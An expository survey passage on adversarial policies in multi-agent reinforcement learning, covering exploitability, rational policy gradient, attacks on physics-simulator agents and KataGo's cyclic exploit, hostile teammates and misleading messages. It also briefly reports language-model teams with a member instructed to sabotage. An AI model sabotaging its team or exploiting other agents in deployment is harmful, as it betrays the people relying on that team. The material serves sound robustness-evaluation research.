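*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game liar's poker. Adversaries earned about 1.0 per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the bound would also fall if the later versions' weaknesses were merely harder for the adversaries' learning method to find.

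With many players, even a true exploitability of zero may be weak evidence of skill. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives the example of agents that all follow a prearranged list of moves and unite against any player who departs from it. A lone exploiter would do badly against them, though none of them can play the game well.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. As Timbers and colleagues note, a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since an adversary can beat either one every game. They suggest measuring how much training an adversary needs before it wins. An evaluator should therefore report the adversary's training budget along with the loss.

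### What reward to give the adversary

An adversary's reward can be the negative of the victim's reward, the adversary's own reward in the original game, or a reward based on some observable sign that the victim has failed. The first two are the same in a two-player competitive game, but in a mixed game they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same victim, as in the forager game. Each cell in the table gives the adversary's best response and the victim's return.

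| Adversary's reward | Victim always waits | Victim always takes |
|---|---|---|
| Negative of the victim's reward | Takes; victim earns 0 | Takes; victim earns 1 |
| Its own harvest | Waits; victim earns 20 | Takes; victim earns 1 |
| 1 when the patch runs out | Takes; victim earns 0 | Takes or waits; victim earns 1 or 3 |

An adversary rewarded with the negative of the victim's reward looks for the victim's worst case. Against this adversary, a victim that always waits earns nothing, while one that always takes still earns at least 1. This reward suits an evaluator who wants a guarantee, but using it requires knowing the victim's reward function, which the victim's developer knows and an outside attacker may not.

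An adversary that pursues its own harvest can be used to predict what a selfish stranger would do. With γ = 0.9, it leaves the waiting forager alone, because waiting earns it 20 and taking earns it 3. Even a spiteful partner spares the patch at this γ unless it puts a weight below −0.85 on the victim's reward. A less patient selfish partner, with γ below 1/3, takes, and the victim earns 0.

When nobody can write down or observe the victim's reward, the adversary can be rewarded for a sign of failure, such as a car leaving the road or a robot falling. Gleave and colleagues, for example, gave the adversary a positive reward when it won the game and a negative one when it lost or drew. But a sign of failure can appear even when the adversary has done no harm. A forager that always takes exhausts the patch on the first step whatever its partner does, so an adversary rewarded for an exhausted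 patch collects its reward even if it waits and the victim earns 3. Comparing the victim's results with and without the adversary guards against mistaking the sign for harm.

### When a loss does not show a flaw

Gleave and colleagues ran their tests only in competitive games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task such as driving. Even a careful driver could hardly use a road without relying on other drivers to stay in their lanes. If an adversary causes a crash by swerving into the victim, the victim's driving may not be at fault.

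Always waiting in the forager game raises the same problem. This policy earns 20 with a partner that also waits, which is the most any policy can earn with that partner, but an adversary can reduce its reward to 0. The most any policy can guarantee is the security value of 1, so the exploitability of always waiting is only 1. A forager that waits with probability p at every step earns 1 − p in the worst case, so its exploitability is p. Whether a possible loss of 1 is a flaw depends on how likely a hostile partner is and how much a good partner is worth.

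Exploitability excludes harm that no policy could have avoided, but in a cooperative game it may also exclude all avoidable harm. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which both players receive the number in the cell their actions select.

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
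| **Victim plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Victim plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimizes the victim's reward always plays E, and the victim gets −1 whatever it does. The security value is therefore −1, and every policy has an exploitability of zero. But a victim that always plays A still has a weakness, because it earns 0 with a partner that plays D, when B would have earned 1. The adversary never exposes this weakness because E lowers the victim's reward further, and training against E can't teach the victim to prefer one action over another.

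Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, meaning behaviour by which an agent acts against its own reward in the original game because its training objective tells it to. Their remedy is to require the adversary to be rational in a weak sense: its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might follow. In symbols, the adversary solves

max over π of O(π, victim), subject to π ∈ BR(π′) for some π′,

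where O is the adversarial objective, such as the negative of the victim's return, and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′.

In the matrix, E is worse than C and D against every partner, so the requirement rules it out. D is a best response to B, so the adversary may play it. Against a victim that always plays A, the adversary chooses D and the victim earns 0. The victim can improve by playing B more often. If it plays A with probability p, it earns p against C and 1 − p against D, so it does best by playing A and B with equal probability, which guarantees it 0.5 against any rational partner.

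Requiring the adversary to be rational changes nothing in a two-player competitive game, because the most harmful policy is already a best response to the victim. In other games, the requirement may rule out the behavior that made a victim look weak. Lauffer and colleagues describe a cooperative game in which one of the partner's actions earns both players 1 whatever the victim does, while the other two earn at most 0.9. An ordinary adversary playing the partner switches between the two worse actions to hurt the victim. A rational adversary has to choose the action worth 1, so it finds no weakness in the victim.

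The requirement still allows adversaries that harm the victim, because the partner that justifies the adversary's policy need not resemble the victim. In the forager game, always taking is a best response to another forager that always takes, so it meets the requirement. The waiting victim's reward still falls to 0, even though the adversary earns 3 against this victim and could have earned 20. Lauffer and colleagues similarly found that in the game of chicken, ordinary and rational adversaries both drive straight on. The requirement removes senseless partners but keeps ruthless or mistaken ones, which a deployed agent might well meet.

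### Rational policy gradient

It is hard to check during training whether a policy is a best response to some possible partner. Lauffer and colleagues' method, rational policy gradient, builds the condition into the adversary's training instead. The adversary only ever learns to raise its own reward, but it does so in a copy of the game where an extra agent, the manipulator, takes the victim's place. The manipulator's goal is to teach the adversary habits that will hurt the real victim. With a fixed victim, each round of training works as follows:

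1. Make a temporary copy of the adversary's policy.
2. Let the copy play against the manipulator and take one or more learning steps towards a higher reward for itself.
3. Play the updated copy against the victim and record the victim's return.
4. Work out how a small change in the manipulator's policy would have changed what the copy learned, and so the victim's return. Adjust the manipulator to make that return lower.
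5. Let the real adversary take one learning step against the adjusted manipulator.

In the matrix example, when the victim plays A, the manipulator learns to play B. The adversary responds with D because D earns the most against B, but D does badly with the victim. After training, the experimenter discards the manipulator and keeps the adversary.

The fourth step is the difficult one. It requires differentiating through the copy's learning steps, a technique known as opponent shaping. If θ′ is the copy's parameters after learning and θᴹ is the manipulator's parameters, the update is

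θᴹ ← θᴹ + η∇O(θ′(θᴹ), victim),

where η is a step size and the gradient is with respect to θᴹ. The manipulator affects O only through what it teaches.

The manipulator could still exploit a loophole by leaving the adversary so unprepared for the victim that the adversary behaves erratically when they meet. To prevent this, the adversary also plays some training games with the victim, again to raise its own reward. These games carry a small weight, 0.1 in the kitchen experiments described next, because the manipulator loses its influence if the weight is too large.

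Lauffer and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a reward for delivering soup. The victim, a policy trained by self-play in a cramped kitchen, scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself. An ordinary adversary blocked the plate dispenser, so no soup was delivered. The rational adversary cut the score to 4.6 by moving anticlockwise. The victim had learned to move clockwise around its partner, so the two cooks kept getting in each other's way. This failure is more informative because moving anticlockwise is a reasonable habit for a cook, and a developer can correct the victim's inability to cope with it.

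A second experiment used a grid game in which two agents picked up red or green coins and earned a reward when their colours matched. Neither agent could see where the other was. The experimenters tested fixed victims against an ordinary adversary, a rational one, and a rational one that maximises regret. The regret-maximising adversary looks for behaviour that the victim handles badly but a third agent handles well, which shows that the victim could have done better.

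| Victim's training | Reward in training | Ordinary adversary | Rational adversary | Rational adversary that maximises regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With an ordinary adversary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| With a rational adversary that maximises regret | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The ordinary adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by refusing to collect coins, so its results do not distinguish good victims from bad ones. A victim that trained with this kind of adversary learned nothing. The self-play victim looks almost perfect against the plain rational adversary but scores only 0.16 against the one that maximises regret. A search for rational adversaries therefore also gives only a lower bound and can miss a severe weakness.

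Self-sabotage can also distort the search for diverse partners. Some methods train a population of agents to score well with themselves and badly with one another, assuming that a low joint score reveals different conventions. In the cramped kitchen, one such method scored 240 within pairs and 1.25 between pairs, but the second score was low only because the agents blocked the plate dispenser when they met a stranger. With rational policy gradient, the score between pairs was also 240. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has little real diversity. That seems at odds with their own anticlockwise adversary, which made a self-play policy fail in the same kitchen without blocking anything.

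Rival methods try to prevent sabotage by making it hard for an agent to tell whether it is playing with its usual partner or a stranger. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) tests one such method, which simulates new continuations from situations reached with either kind of partner. In the test environment, an agent could sabotage an episode by leaving the field, so the experimenters measured sabotage by counting episodes that ended early. The new method produced significantly less sabotage than two earlier ones. Lauffer and colleagues object that hiding the partner's identity cannot fully solve the problem, because sabotage can be rewarded even in a matrix game, where there is nothing to observe. For example, an action that lowers the reward by 0.1 with the usual partner and by 1 with a stranger improves the population's diversity score, even though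 another action is better with both.

Rational policy gradient has not been proven to converge to rational policies. Its adversaries are called "rational" because of how they are trained, but no one has verified that they are rational. An evaluator can at least check that an adversary scores well with its manipulator. The gradient estimates are noisy and need large batches of games, and adding manipulators made population training about three times slower.

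### Nature as the adversary

Sometimes the threat is an uncertain environment and not another agent. A robust Markov decision process describes this case by giving each state and action a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible transition probabilities and assuming the worst of them:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

This equation represents the fictitious opponent described earlier. Garrido-Merchán shows that the model is a two-player competitive stochastic game in which nature picks p after seeing the agent's action. Shapley's argument applies, so repeated updating converges to a unique value.

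The order of moves matters. Suppose a robot has to cross one of two bridges, nature floods one of them, and a successful crossing is worth 10. If nature chooses after seeing the robot's choice, the robot is sure to get 0, so a deterministic policy is good enough. If nature has to choose first, the robot needs to randomise, and it can average 5 by tossing a coin. Garrido-Merchán points out that the question of who moves first also arises whenever a developer trains a robot against a learned source of disturbances. The order then depends on whether the disturbance network receives the robot's current action as an input.

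A hostile agent that moves at the same time as the victim is like nature choosing first. The robust model leaves out that agent's own reward, so it does not distinguish between a partner that would gain by harming the victim and one that would ruin itself. The modeller can therefore restrain the adversary only by shrinking the set of possible transitions. Leaving out the reward is reasonable for floods and worn tyres, which have no interests, but it discards useful information about rivals and teammates.

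### False observations

An attacker with access to an agent's sensors can change what the agent sees without changing the world. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) models this as a state-adversarial Markov game. The agents share a reward, and each has its own adversary. When the true state is s, each adversary shows its agent a state from an allowed set that contains s and similar states. The agent acts on what it sees, but rewards and transitions still depend on the true state.

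With the agents' policies fixed, the adversaries again face a Markov decision process, so a worst-case attack exists. But Han and colleagues proved that the agents may have no policy that is best in every state under attack, and that there may be no Nash equilibrium that holds from every state.

A one-step example with a single agent shows why there may be no best policy and no equilibrium. Only the action "left" earns 1 in state 1, and only "right" earns 1 in state 2. All other rewards are 0, and the adversary can show the agent either state in place of the other. Always going left guarantees 1 in state 1, and always going right guarantees 1 in state 2, but no policy guarantees 1 in both, so no policy is best in both. There is also no equilibrium, because one policy could be the best response in both states only if the adversary's signals revealed the true state, and the adversary would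 then gain by swapping them. Bowling and Veloso's three-state game had no equilibrium for a related reason, since its players also had to act the same way in different states.

Han and colleagues instead propose maximising the worst-case return averaged over the starting states, and they prove that a policy which does this exists in every finite game of this type. If play starts in state 1 with probability 0.7, that policy always goes left and has a value of 0.7. However, it fails whenever play starts in state 2, so a designer needs to know how often each state occurs and how bad it would be to fail there.

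### Hostile teammates nobody can identify

The models so far assume that the victim's designer knows where the threat comes from. In a swarm of robots, any member might malfunction or fall under an attacker's control, and the others may not know which. Li and colleagues represent this as a Bayesian game, in which each agent has a hidden type, drawn at random at the start. Type 0 agents cooperate, while an attacker chooses the actions of type 1 agents to minimise the team's return. The types are a fixed part of the state that the cooperative agents cannot see, so the model is a partially observable stochastic game.

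Some earlier methods trained every agent as if all its teammates were hostile, which makes teams very cautious. Others maximised the average return over the possible types, without adjusting to what happens during play. Li and colleagues call this second goal ex ante robustness. They prefer ex interim robustness, in which each agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the others during play and acts on them.

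Suppose that a sound robot misses a handover 10% of the time and a hostile one 80% of the time, and that 5% of robots are hostile. After one missed handover, the probability that a robot is hostile is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.

After two misses in a row it is 0.77, and after three it is 0.96. A policy that updates its beliefs can keep working with the robot after the first miss and route around it after the third, while a policy that ignores the misses has to treat the robot the same way throughout.

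Li and colleagues proved that equilibria of both kinds exist in finite games, though the agents may need to randomise. They also proved that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst-case attacker. The proof relies on beliefs converging to the true types, which requires hostile agents to behave differently from sound ones. If an attacker imitates a sound agent until one decisive moment, its earlier behaviour provides no evidence of its type for a Bayesian update. The forager game is an extreme case because the first hostile act exhausts the patch, so the victim identifies its partner too late to use the knowledge.

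## Finding behaviour that acts as a natural adversarial example

Training an adversary against a fixed victim shows how much the victim can lose, but not why. The adversary may play better than the victim's earlier opponents, get in the victim's way, or exploit a gap in the rules. It may also produce observations that the victim reacts to badly but a competent player would handle without trouble. Only this last case is a natural adversarial example, and the win rate alone is not enough to distinguish it from the others.

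### The search procedure

Gleave and colleagues introduced a procedure in 2019 that most later work follows:

1. Freeze the victim's policy.
2. Train an adversary against it with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on the outcome of the game.
3. Measure how often the adversary wins, and compare it with ordinary opponents, an opponent that acts at random and one that does nothing.
4. Change one condition at a time to find out why the adversary wins, for instance by hiding it from the victim.

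Freezing the victim turns the search into a single-agent problem. The ordinary opponents in the third step show how often a policy wins by playing the game as intended. The random and motionless opponents test whether the victim fails against anything unfamiliar. A victim trained by self-play has rarely met an opponent that lies still, so it might fall over whenever it sees one. If so, defeating it would not require a trained adversary.

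### An opponent that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that other researchers had published for four two-player games in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids in a round arena each try to stay standing until the other falls, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each policy observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

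The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen past versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. For each victim, the experimenters trained five adversaries from different random starting points and kept the best.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The adversaries in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground and beat most victims more often than normal goalkeepers did.

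This trick cannot work in Sumo Humans, where a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

In You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, the random and motionless opponents won less than 1% of the time. A humanoid that applies no force to its joints also collapses, so lying on the ground is not enough to defeat the runner. The evidence from Kick and Defend is weaker, because the random and motionless goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of games. Some of the adversary's success in that game may come from kickers coping badly with any unusual goalkeeper.

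### What the blinding test establishes

Gleave and colleagues then repeated You Shall Not Pass with a blinded runner. Its policy stayed the same, but it always received a fixed value, typical of the start of a game, in place of the blocker's position. The table shows the percentage of games that each blocker won.

| | Runner sees the blocker | Blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal blocker** | 47% | 78% |
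| **Adversary** | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner to its opponent's position makes it worse against a normal blocker, which it can no longer dodge. But the blinded runner almost always beats the adversary, to which it usually loses when it can see. If the adversary won by tripping the runner or standing in its way, it would still beat a blinded runner. If it were good at blocking, it would stop a blinded runner at least as often as the normal blocker does. The adversary must therefore win because seeing its position affects the runner's decisions.

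A blinding test is informative about the adversary only if the victim can still play without the missing information. Here the blinded runner can clearly run, and it still beats the normal blocker 22% of the time.

The four win rates also show that no single scale of strength can rank these policies, because the adversary beats the sighted runner more often than the normal blocker does but beats the blinded runner less often. On the Elo scale, for example, with the sighted runner at 0, the results in the table put the normal blocker at −21 and the adversary at 315. The blinded runner's losses to the normal blocker put it at −241. The adversary is then 556 points above the blinded runner, so it should win 96% of their games, but it wins 1%.

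Gleave and colleagues found this surprising because human experts at football and sumo reliably beat amateurs, which suggests that skill in these games should be easy to rank. They advise caution with self-play, which relies on the assumption that a policy that beats its predecessors is better in general. The runner also does much better against the adversary when it has less information, whereas in theory an ideal Bayesian reasoner never does worse on average by having more.

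### Observations and network activations

An adversary should confuse a victim more easily when it controls more of what the victim observes. Gleave and colleagues tested this by comparing the two sumo games. A humanoid victim observes 24 numbers that describe the adversary's joint positions, while a four-legged victim observes only 15. The adversary won much less often in the four-legged game, which fits the explanation. But the comparison covers only two kinds of body, and a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

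The experimenters also recorded the activations (the outputs of the artificial neurons) in the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to a victim's activations during games against one normal opponent, then used the model to calculate how probable the victim's activations were against other opponents. The activations were least probable against the adversary. Against other normal opponents, they were usually almost as probable as in new games against the original opponent, though in Sumo Humans they were as improbable as against a random opponent.

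Unusual activations cannot fully explain the adversary's success. The victim's activations were only slightly more probable against the random opponent than against the adversary, yet the random opponent almost never won in You Shall Not Pass or sumo. Training seems to have found particular unusual situations in which the victim acts badly, though it copes with many others.

### An attack on a superhuman Go program

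The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have been due to incomplete training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a much stronger victim, KataGo, then the best publicly available Go program. KataGo searches through possible continuations using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of continuations it examines.

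The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their adversary also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In ordinary self-play, a program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves, which would be a mistake against a different player.

The adversary started with a randomly initialised network and would have lost nearly every game against the full version of KataGo, so it first trained against an early version and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. Later in training, the attackers also let KataGo search more.

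The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It took one corner and left scattered stones in the territory that KataGo seemed to control. KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, the scattered stones kept KataGo from counting that territory. The attack stopped working when KataGo used even a little search.

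After the attackers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same training method found a more serious weakness, which the adversary exploits in four stages:

1. It places a small group of stones where KataGo is likely to surround them.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed loop.
3. The adversary surrounds the loop from outside.
4. It captures the whole loop before KataGo defends it.

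This second adversary, known as the cyclic adversary, also beat the original KataGo, which could still pass freely.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helps, but it is not a practical solution because KataGo needs over an hour per move at 10 million visits on high-end consumer hardware.

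KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues studied ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The adversary had trained against opponents that used a lot of search, and seems to have learned to set traps further in advance. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came about eight moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with about six in games with less search.

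### Testing whether the Go adversary is strong

Wang and colleagues tested whether weak players could beat the two adversaries. A blinding test would make little sense in Go, because a player who could not see the opponent's stones could hardly play at all. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat both. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. A novice can therefore beat the adversary that defeats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals.

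The human games were an imperfect test because the adversary's search predicted that its opponents would reply as KataGo would. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the adversaries often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

The adversary's strategy also seems narrow, judging by its scores. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ten of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and the ban on early passing. The adversary won eight of them by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to set up one capture, and when the capture fails it has almost nothing left.

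The adversary could also have won simply because training had made it better at Go. The attackers therefore tracked how much computing power they used as well as win rates. The cyclic adversary used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, which is a lot for an attack but too little to suggest it was just a longer-trained Go program.

To test whether KataGo would lose to play that was merely unfamiliar, Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that played at random, stayed near the edge, moved in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. The edge program won 45% of its games as white against KataGo without search, but none of the programs did well once KataGo had four visits per move. An earlier version of KataGo without search lost every game to the random program, so a high win rate against that version would not have been evidence of a sophisticated attack.

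### Transfer to other programs and human players

The cyclic adversary also beat programs it had never trained against, winning 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and did far better with it. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. He also won after giving that program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move, and other people have since used the strategy against several more programs.

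The human results show that the weakness is a general pattern, not a memorised sequence of moves. They also suggest that the adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo understate how vulnerable those programs are, because the adversary's search was based on KataGo's replies, while a person could adjust the plan to each opponent. An attacker could therefore find a weakness in a publicly available program and exploit it in a closed one.

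Other strong Go programs have similar problems. Wang and colleagues note that an adversary from Timbers and colleagues won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero that played without search, and 65% when the replica used 800 search visits.

### Games whose rewards do not sum to zero

Gleave and colleagues rewarded their adversary only for winning. Many games also give rewards along the way, for instance for collecting resources, so an adversary can raise its own return without hurting the victim. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore trained the adversary to maximise the difference between the two returns:

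Vα − Vν

Here α is again the adversary and ν the victim. Such an adversary would take against a forager that always waits, because 3 − 0 is more than 20 − 20. The method assumes that the attacker can observe the victim's rewards during training, which Guo and colleagues consider realistic in games where both players can see the relevant statistics. In a strictly competitive game, the method has the same goal as the earlier one.

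The difference between the methods was largest in StarCraft II, where the new adversary won 98% of games and the earlier kind won 31%. Guo and colleagues also repeated the blinding test. The table gives the percentage of games that the victim won or drew.

| Game | New adversary, victim sees it | New adversary, victim blinded | Earlier method, victim sees it | Earlier method, victim blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
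| Kick and Defend | 14 | 94 | 45 | 97 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26 | 98 | 48 | 97 |
| Sumo Humans | 53 | 67 | 65 | 68 |
| Sumo Ants | 86 | 87 | 91 | 95 |
| StarCraft II | 2 | 24 | 64 | 98 |

Blinding the victim protects it in the first two games, as it did for Gleave and colleagues. In Sumo Ants it barely changes the new adversary's results, because this adversary forces a draw rather than confusing the victim. It jumps to the ground before the players touch, which counts as a draw under the rules Guo and colleagues used, so the victim rarely loses but cannot win. Retraining the victim's network to interpret its observations better would not fix this, because the flaw is in the rules.

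The StarCraft II result is harder to interpret. The blinded victim avoided defeat in 98% of games against the earlier adversary, so blinding did not make it helpless, but it still lost about three-quarters of its games to the new adversary. This suggests that the new adversary wins largely by playing well against the victim and only partly by confusing it. A high win rate may therefore have several causes, and the blinding test can roughly show how much each contributes.

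### Neutral agents that never join the task

An agent can act as an adversary without being the victim's opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders to make other agents fail. In StarCraft II, the victims fought an army controlled by the game while the adversaries, which were neutral units, moved around the same map without attacking anyone. In a driving simulator, the adversaries were other cars on the road.

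A bystander has no victory of its own to aim for and usually cannot observe the victims' rewards. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded it for signs of failure, such as damage to the victims or delays in their task. Each bystander saw only part of the scene and learned the outcome only at the end, so a neural network with memory estimated how much each step had contributed. Training adjusted the network to reduce

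(R − Σₜ M(oₜ))²,

where R is the total reward at the end, oₜ is what the bystanders observed at step t, and M(oₜ) is the network's estimate for that step. The estimates thus had to add up to the final result, and the bystanders could learn from them without waiting for the end of each game.

| Victims' task | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
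| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

In StarCraft II, the victims had trained among neutral units that acted at random, so the presence of bystanders was not new to them. But these success rates do not show whether the bystanders confused the victims or obstructed them, since a neutral unit can block a narrow passage and a car can brake in front of another.

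A blinding test could help to separate these causes in StarCraft II, but it would be misleading on the road, because a car that cannot see an obstacle may hit it whether or not seeing it would have confused the car. A better test would put another competent driver in the victim's place. If that driver also crashed, the adversary would have created a situation that was too difficult, but if the driver avoided a crash, the original crash would point to a weakness in the victim.

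### One hostile member of a cooperative team

In a team, the adversary may be one of the victims' partners. The anticlockwise cook that Lauffer and colleagues found is a two-agent example. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied larger teams in which an attacker controls one member and the others follow fixed policies. They modelled this as a partially observable stochastic game with one reward function for the attacker and another that the victims share. The attacker can use the full state during training, but only its own observations afterwards.

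The attacker needs to influence several victims in a way that harms the whole team. Li and colleagues first considered rewarding it for mutual information, which measures how much its action helps to predict a victim's next action:

I = H(victim's action) − H(victim's action | attacker's action)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. But an attacker can raise the mutual information I by adapting to the victims' behaviour instead of changing it. In tests, adding I to the reward often weakened the attack.

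Li and colleagues therefore trained a second agent, used only during training, to choose a target action for each victim that would be worst for the team in the long run. The attacker's reward became

r + λ × (sum over victims of how closely each one's predicted action matches its target),

where r is its basic reward for harming the team and λ is the weight of the extra term. For a choice between separate actions, the closeness score is minus the total difference between the predicted probabilities and certainty of the target action. If a victim has a 70% chance of choosing its target, the score is −(0.3 + 0.3) = −0.6. Raising that chance to 90% improves the score to −0.2, which adds 0.04 to the attacker's reward if λ is 0.1. With λ = 0, the method reduces to that of Gleave and colleagues.

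The attack was the most harmful of those compared in 10 of 12 tasks. Six of the 12 were in StarCraft II, and six involved controlling the joints of simulated robots. In one StarCraft II battle of ten units against eleven, the attacker's teammates split up and reached the enemy at different times, then fired at different targets instead of defeating enemies one by one.

Li and colleagues also tested the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place. The policies were trained in simulation and then controlled the real robots without further learning. With the earlier attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the others gathered as usual. The new attack drew one of the other robots away from the group to join the hostile one. This is better evidence of influence than the attackers' scores, which depended on the distances between all the robots and would rise if the hostile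 robot drove off alone.

Peng and colleagues object that such attacks may succeed only because the team has lost a useful member. They found that making a single member act at random could greatly increase a team's failure rate. This is a serious problem for any claim based on the team's total drop in performance, so an evaluator should compare the adversary with a random or inactive teammate. But every attack in Li and colleagues' comparison took away the same teammate, so losing that teammate cannot by itself explain why their attack did more harm than the others, or why a robot left the group to follow the attacker.

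A hostile teammate does not always do much damage. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of language models on two exercises that involve ranking items by their usefulness for survival, one set on the Moon and the other at sea. When one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team, performance fell only slightly. The paper suggests this is because the teams tended to compromise between members' views, which diluted the saboteur's influence as well as the experts'. However, the saboteur was only following an instruction. An adversary trained against a frozen copy of the team might find a more effective way to mislead it.

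## Modelling messages and testing for malicious communication

An agent that cannot block or outplay another may still mislead it with messages. Communication is malicious when it misleads its receivers in a way that benefits the sender or harms the receivers. The agents' separate rewards help predict when a sender has a reason to mislead.

### A message as an action

In a partially observable stochastic game, an agent's action can have two parts: a physical action uᵢ, such as a step to the left, and a message mᵢ. The rewards and the next state depend only on the physical actions. The messages affect only what other agents observe:

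Rᵢ(s, u), P(s′ | s, u), Z(o | s′, u, m)

Here u and m list the physical actions and messages of all the agents. Such a message, which game theorists call cheap talk, gives its sender no direct reward and can change the sender's return only by changing what a receiver does next.

Garrido-Merchán points out that, as a result, a sender in training gets feedback on its messages only through the receivers' behaviour. If the receivers ignore all messages, the sender has no reason to prefer one message to another, and if the messages carry no information, the receivers lose nothing by ignoring them. Every game with cheap talk therefore has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. Agents that finish training without using their channel may have converged to this equilibrium, in which case a larger channel would not help.

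Sending a message can drain a radio's battery or use a turn in which the agent could have moved. The modeller should then reduce the sender's reward to reflect the loss. This reduction can make messages more credible if it is larger for senders whose message would be false, because they may lose more by sending it than they gain.

### Lying, tampering and motive

A liar is already one of the agents in the game, and sending false messages is among its ordinary actions. Modelling a tamperer, which alters messages that someone else has sent, requires adding an agent that can replace mᵢ before it reaches the receivers. Tampering is a much stronger power than lying because it makes even an honest sender's messages unreliable. In practice, it also requires access to someone else's equipment. A digital signature can reveal that a message was altered on the way, but it doesn't expose a lie, because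 a liar can sign its own false messages.

Senders also differ in what they are rewarded for. A self-interested sender maximises its own return, so it has a reason to mislead receivers only when their mistakes benefit it, whereas a sender whose reward rises when the receivers' rewards fall has a reason to mislead them whenever it can. An evaluator faces the same choice of reward for an adversary that acts physically, and the choice can change the result just as much.

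### An example with two players

Food is on the left or the right with equal probability. The sender sees where it is and says "left" or "right". The receiver hears the message and picks a side, earning 1 if the food is there and 0 otherwise. The table shows what happens if the receiver trusts the sender, with the sender's reward first in each cell.

| Sender's reward | Sender tells the truth | Sender lies |
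|---|---|---|
| 1 if the receiver finds the food | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 if the receiver misses the food | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 whatever the receiver does | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

When the players share a reward, the sender does best by telling the truth. Without messages, the receiver would have to guess and both would average ½, so communication doubles their reward. A reversed code, in which the sender always names the wrong place and the receiver always goes to the other one, would work equally well. As with the agents that had to choose the same symbol, pairs that train separately may settle on different codes, so whether a message is a lie depends on the code its receivers use.

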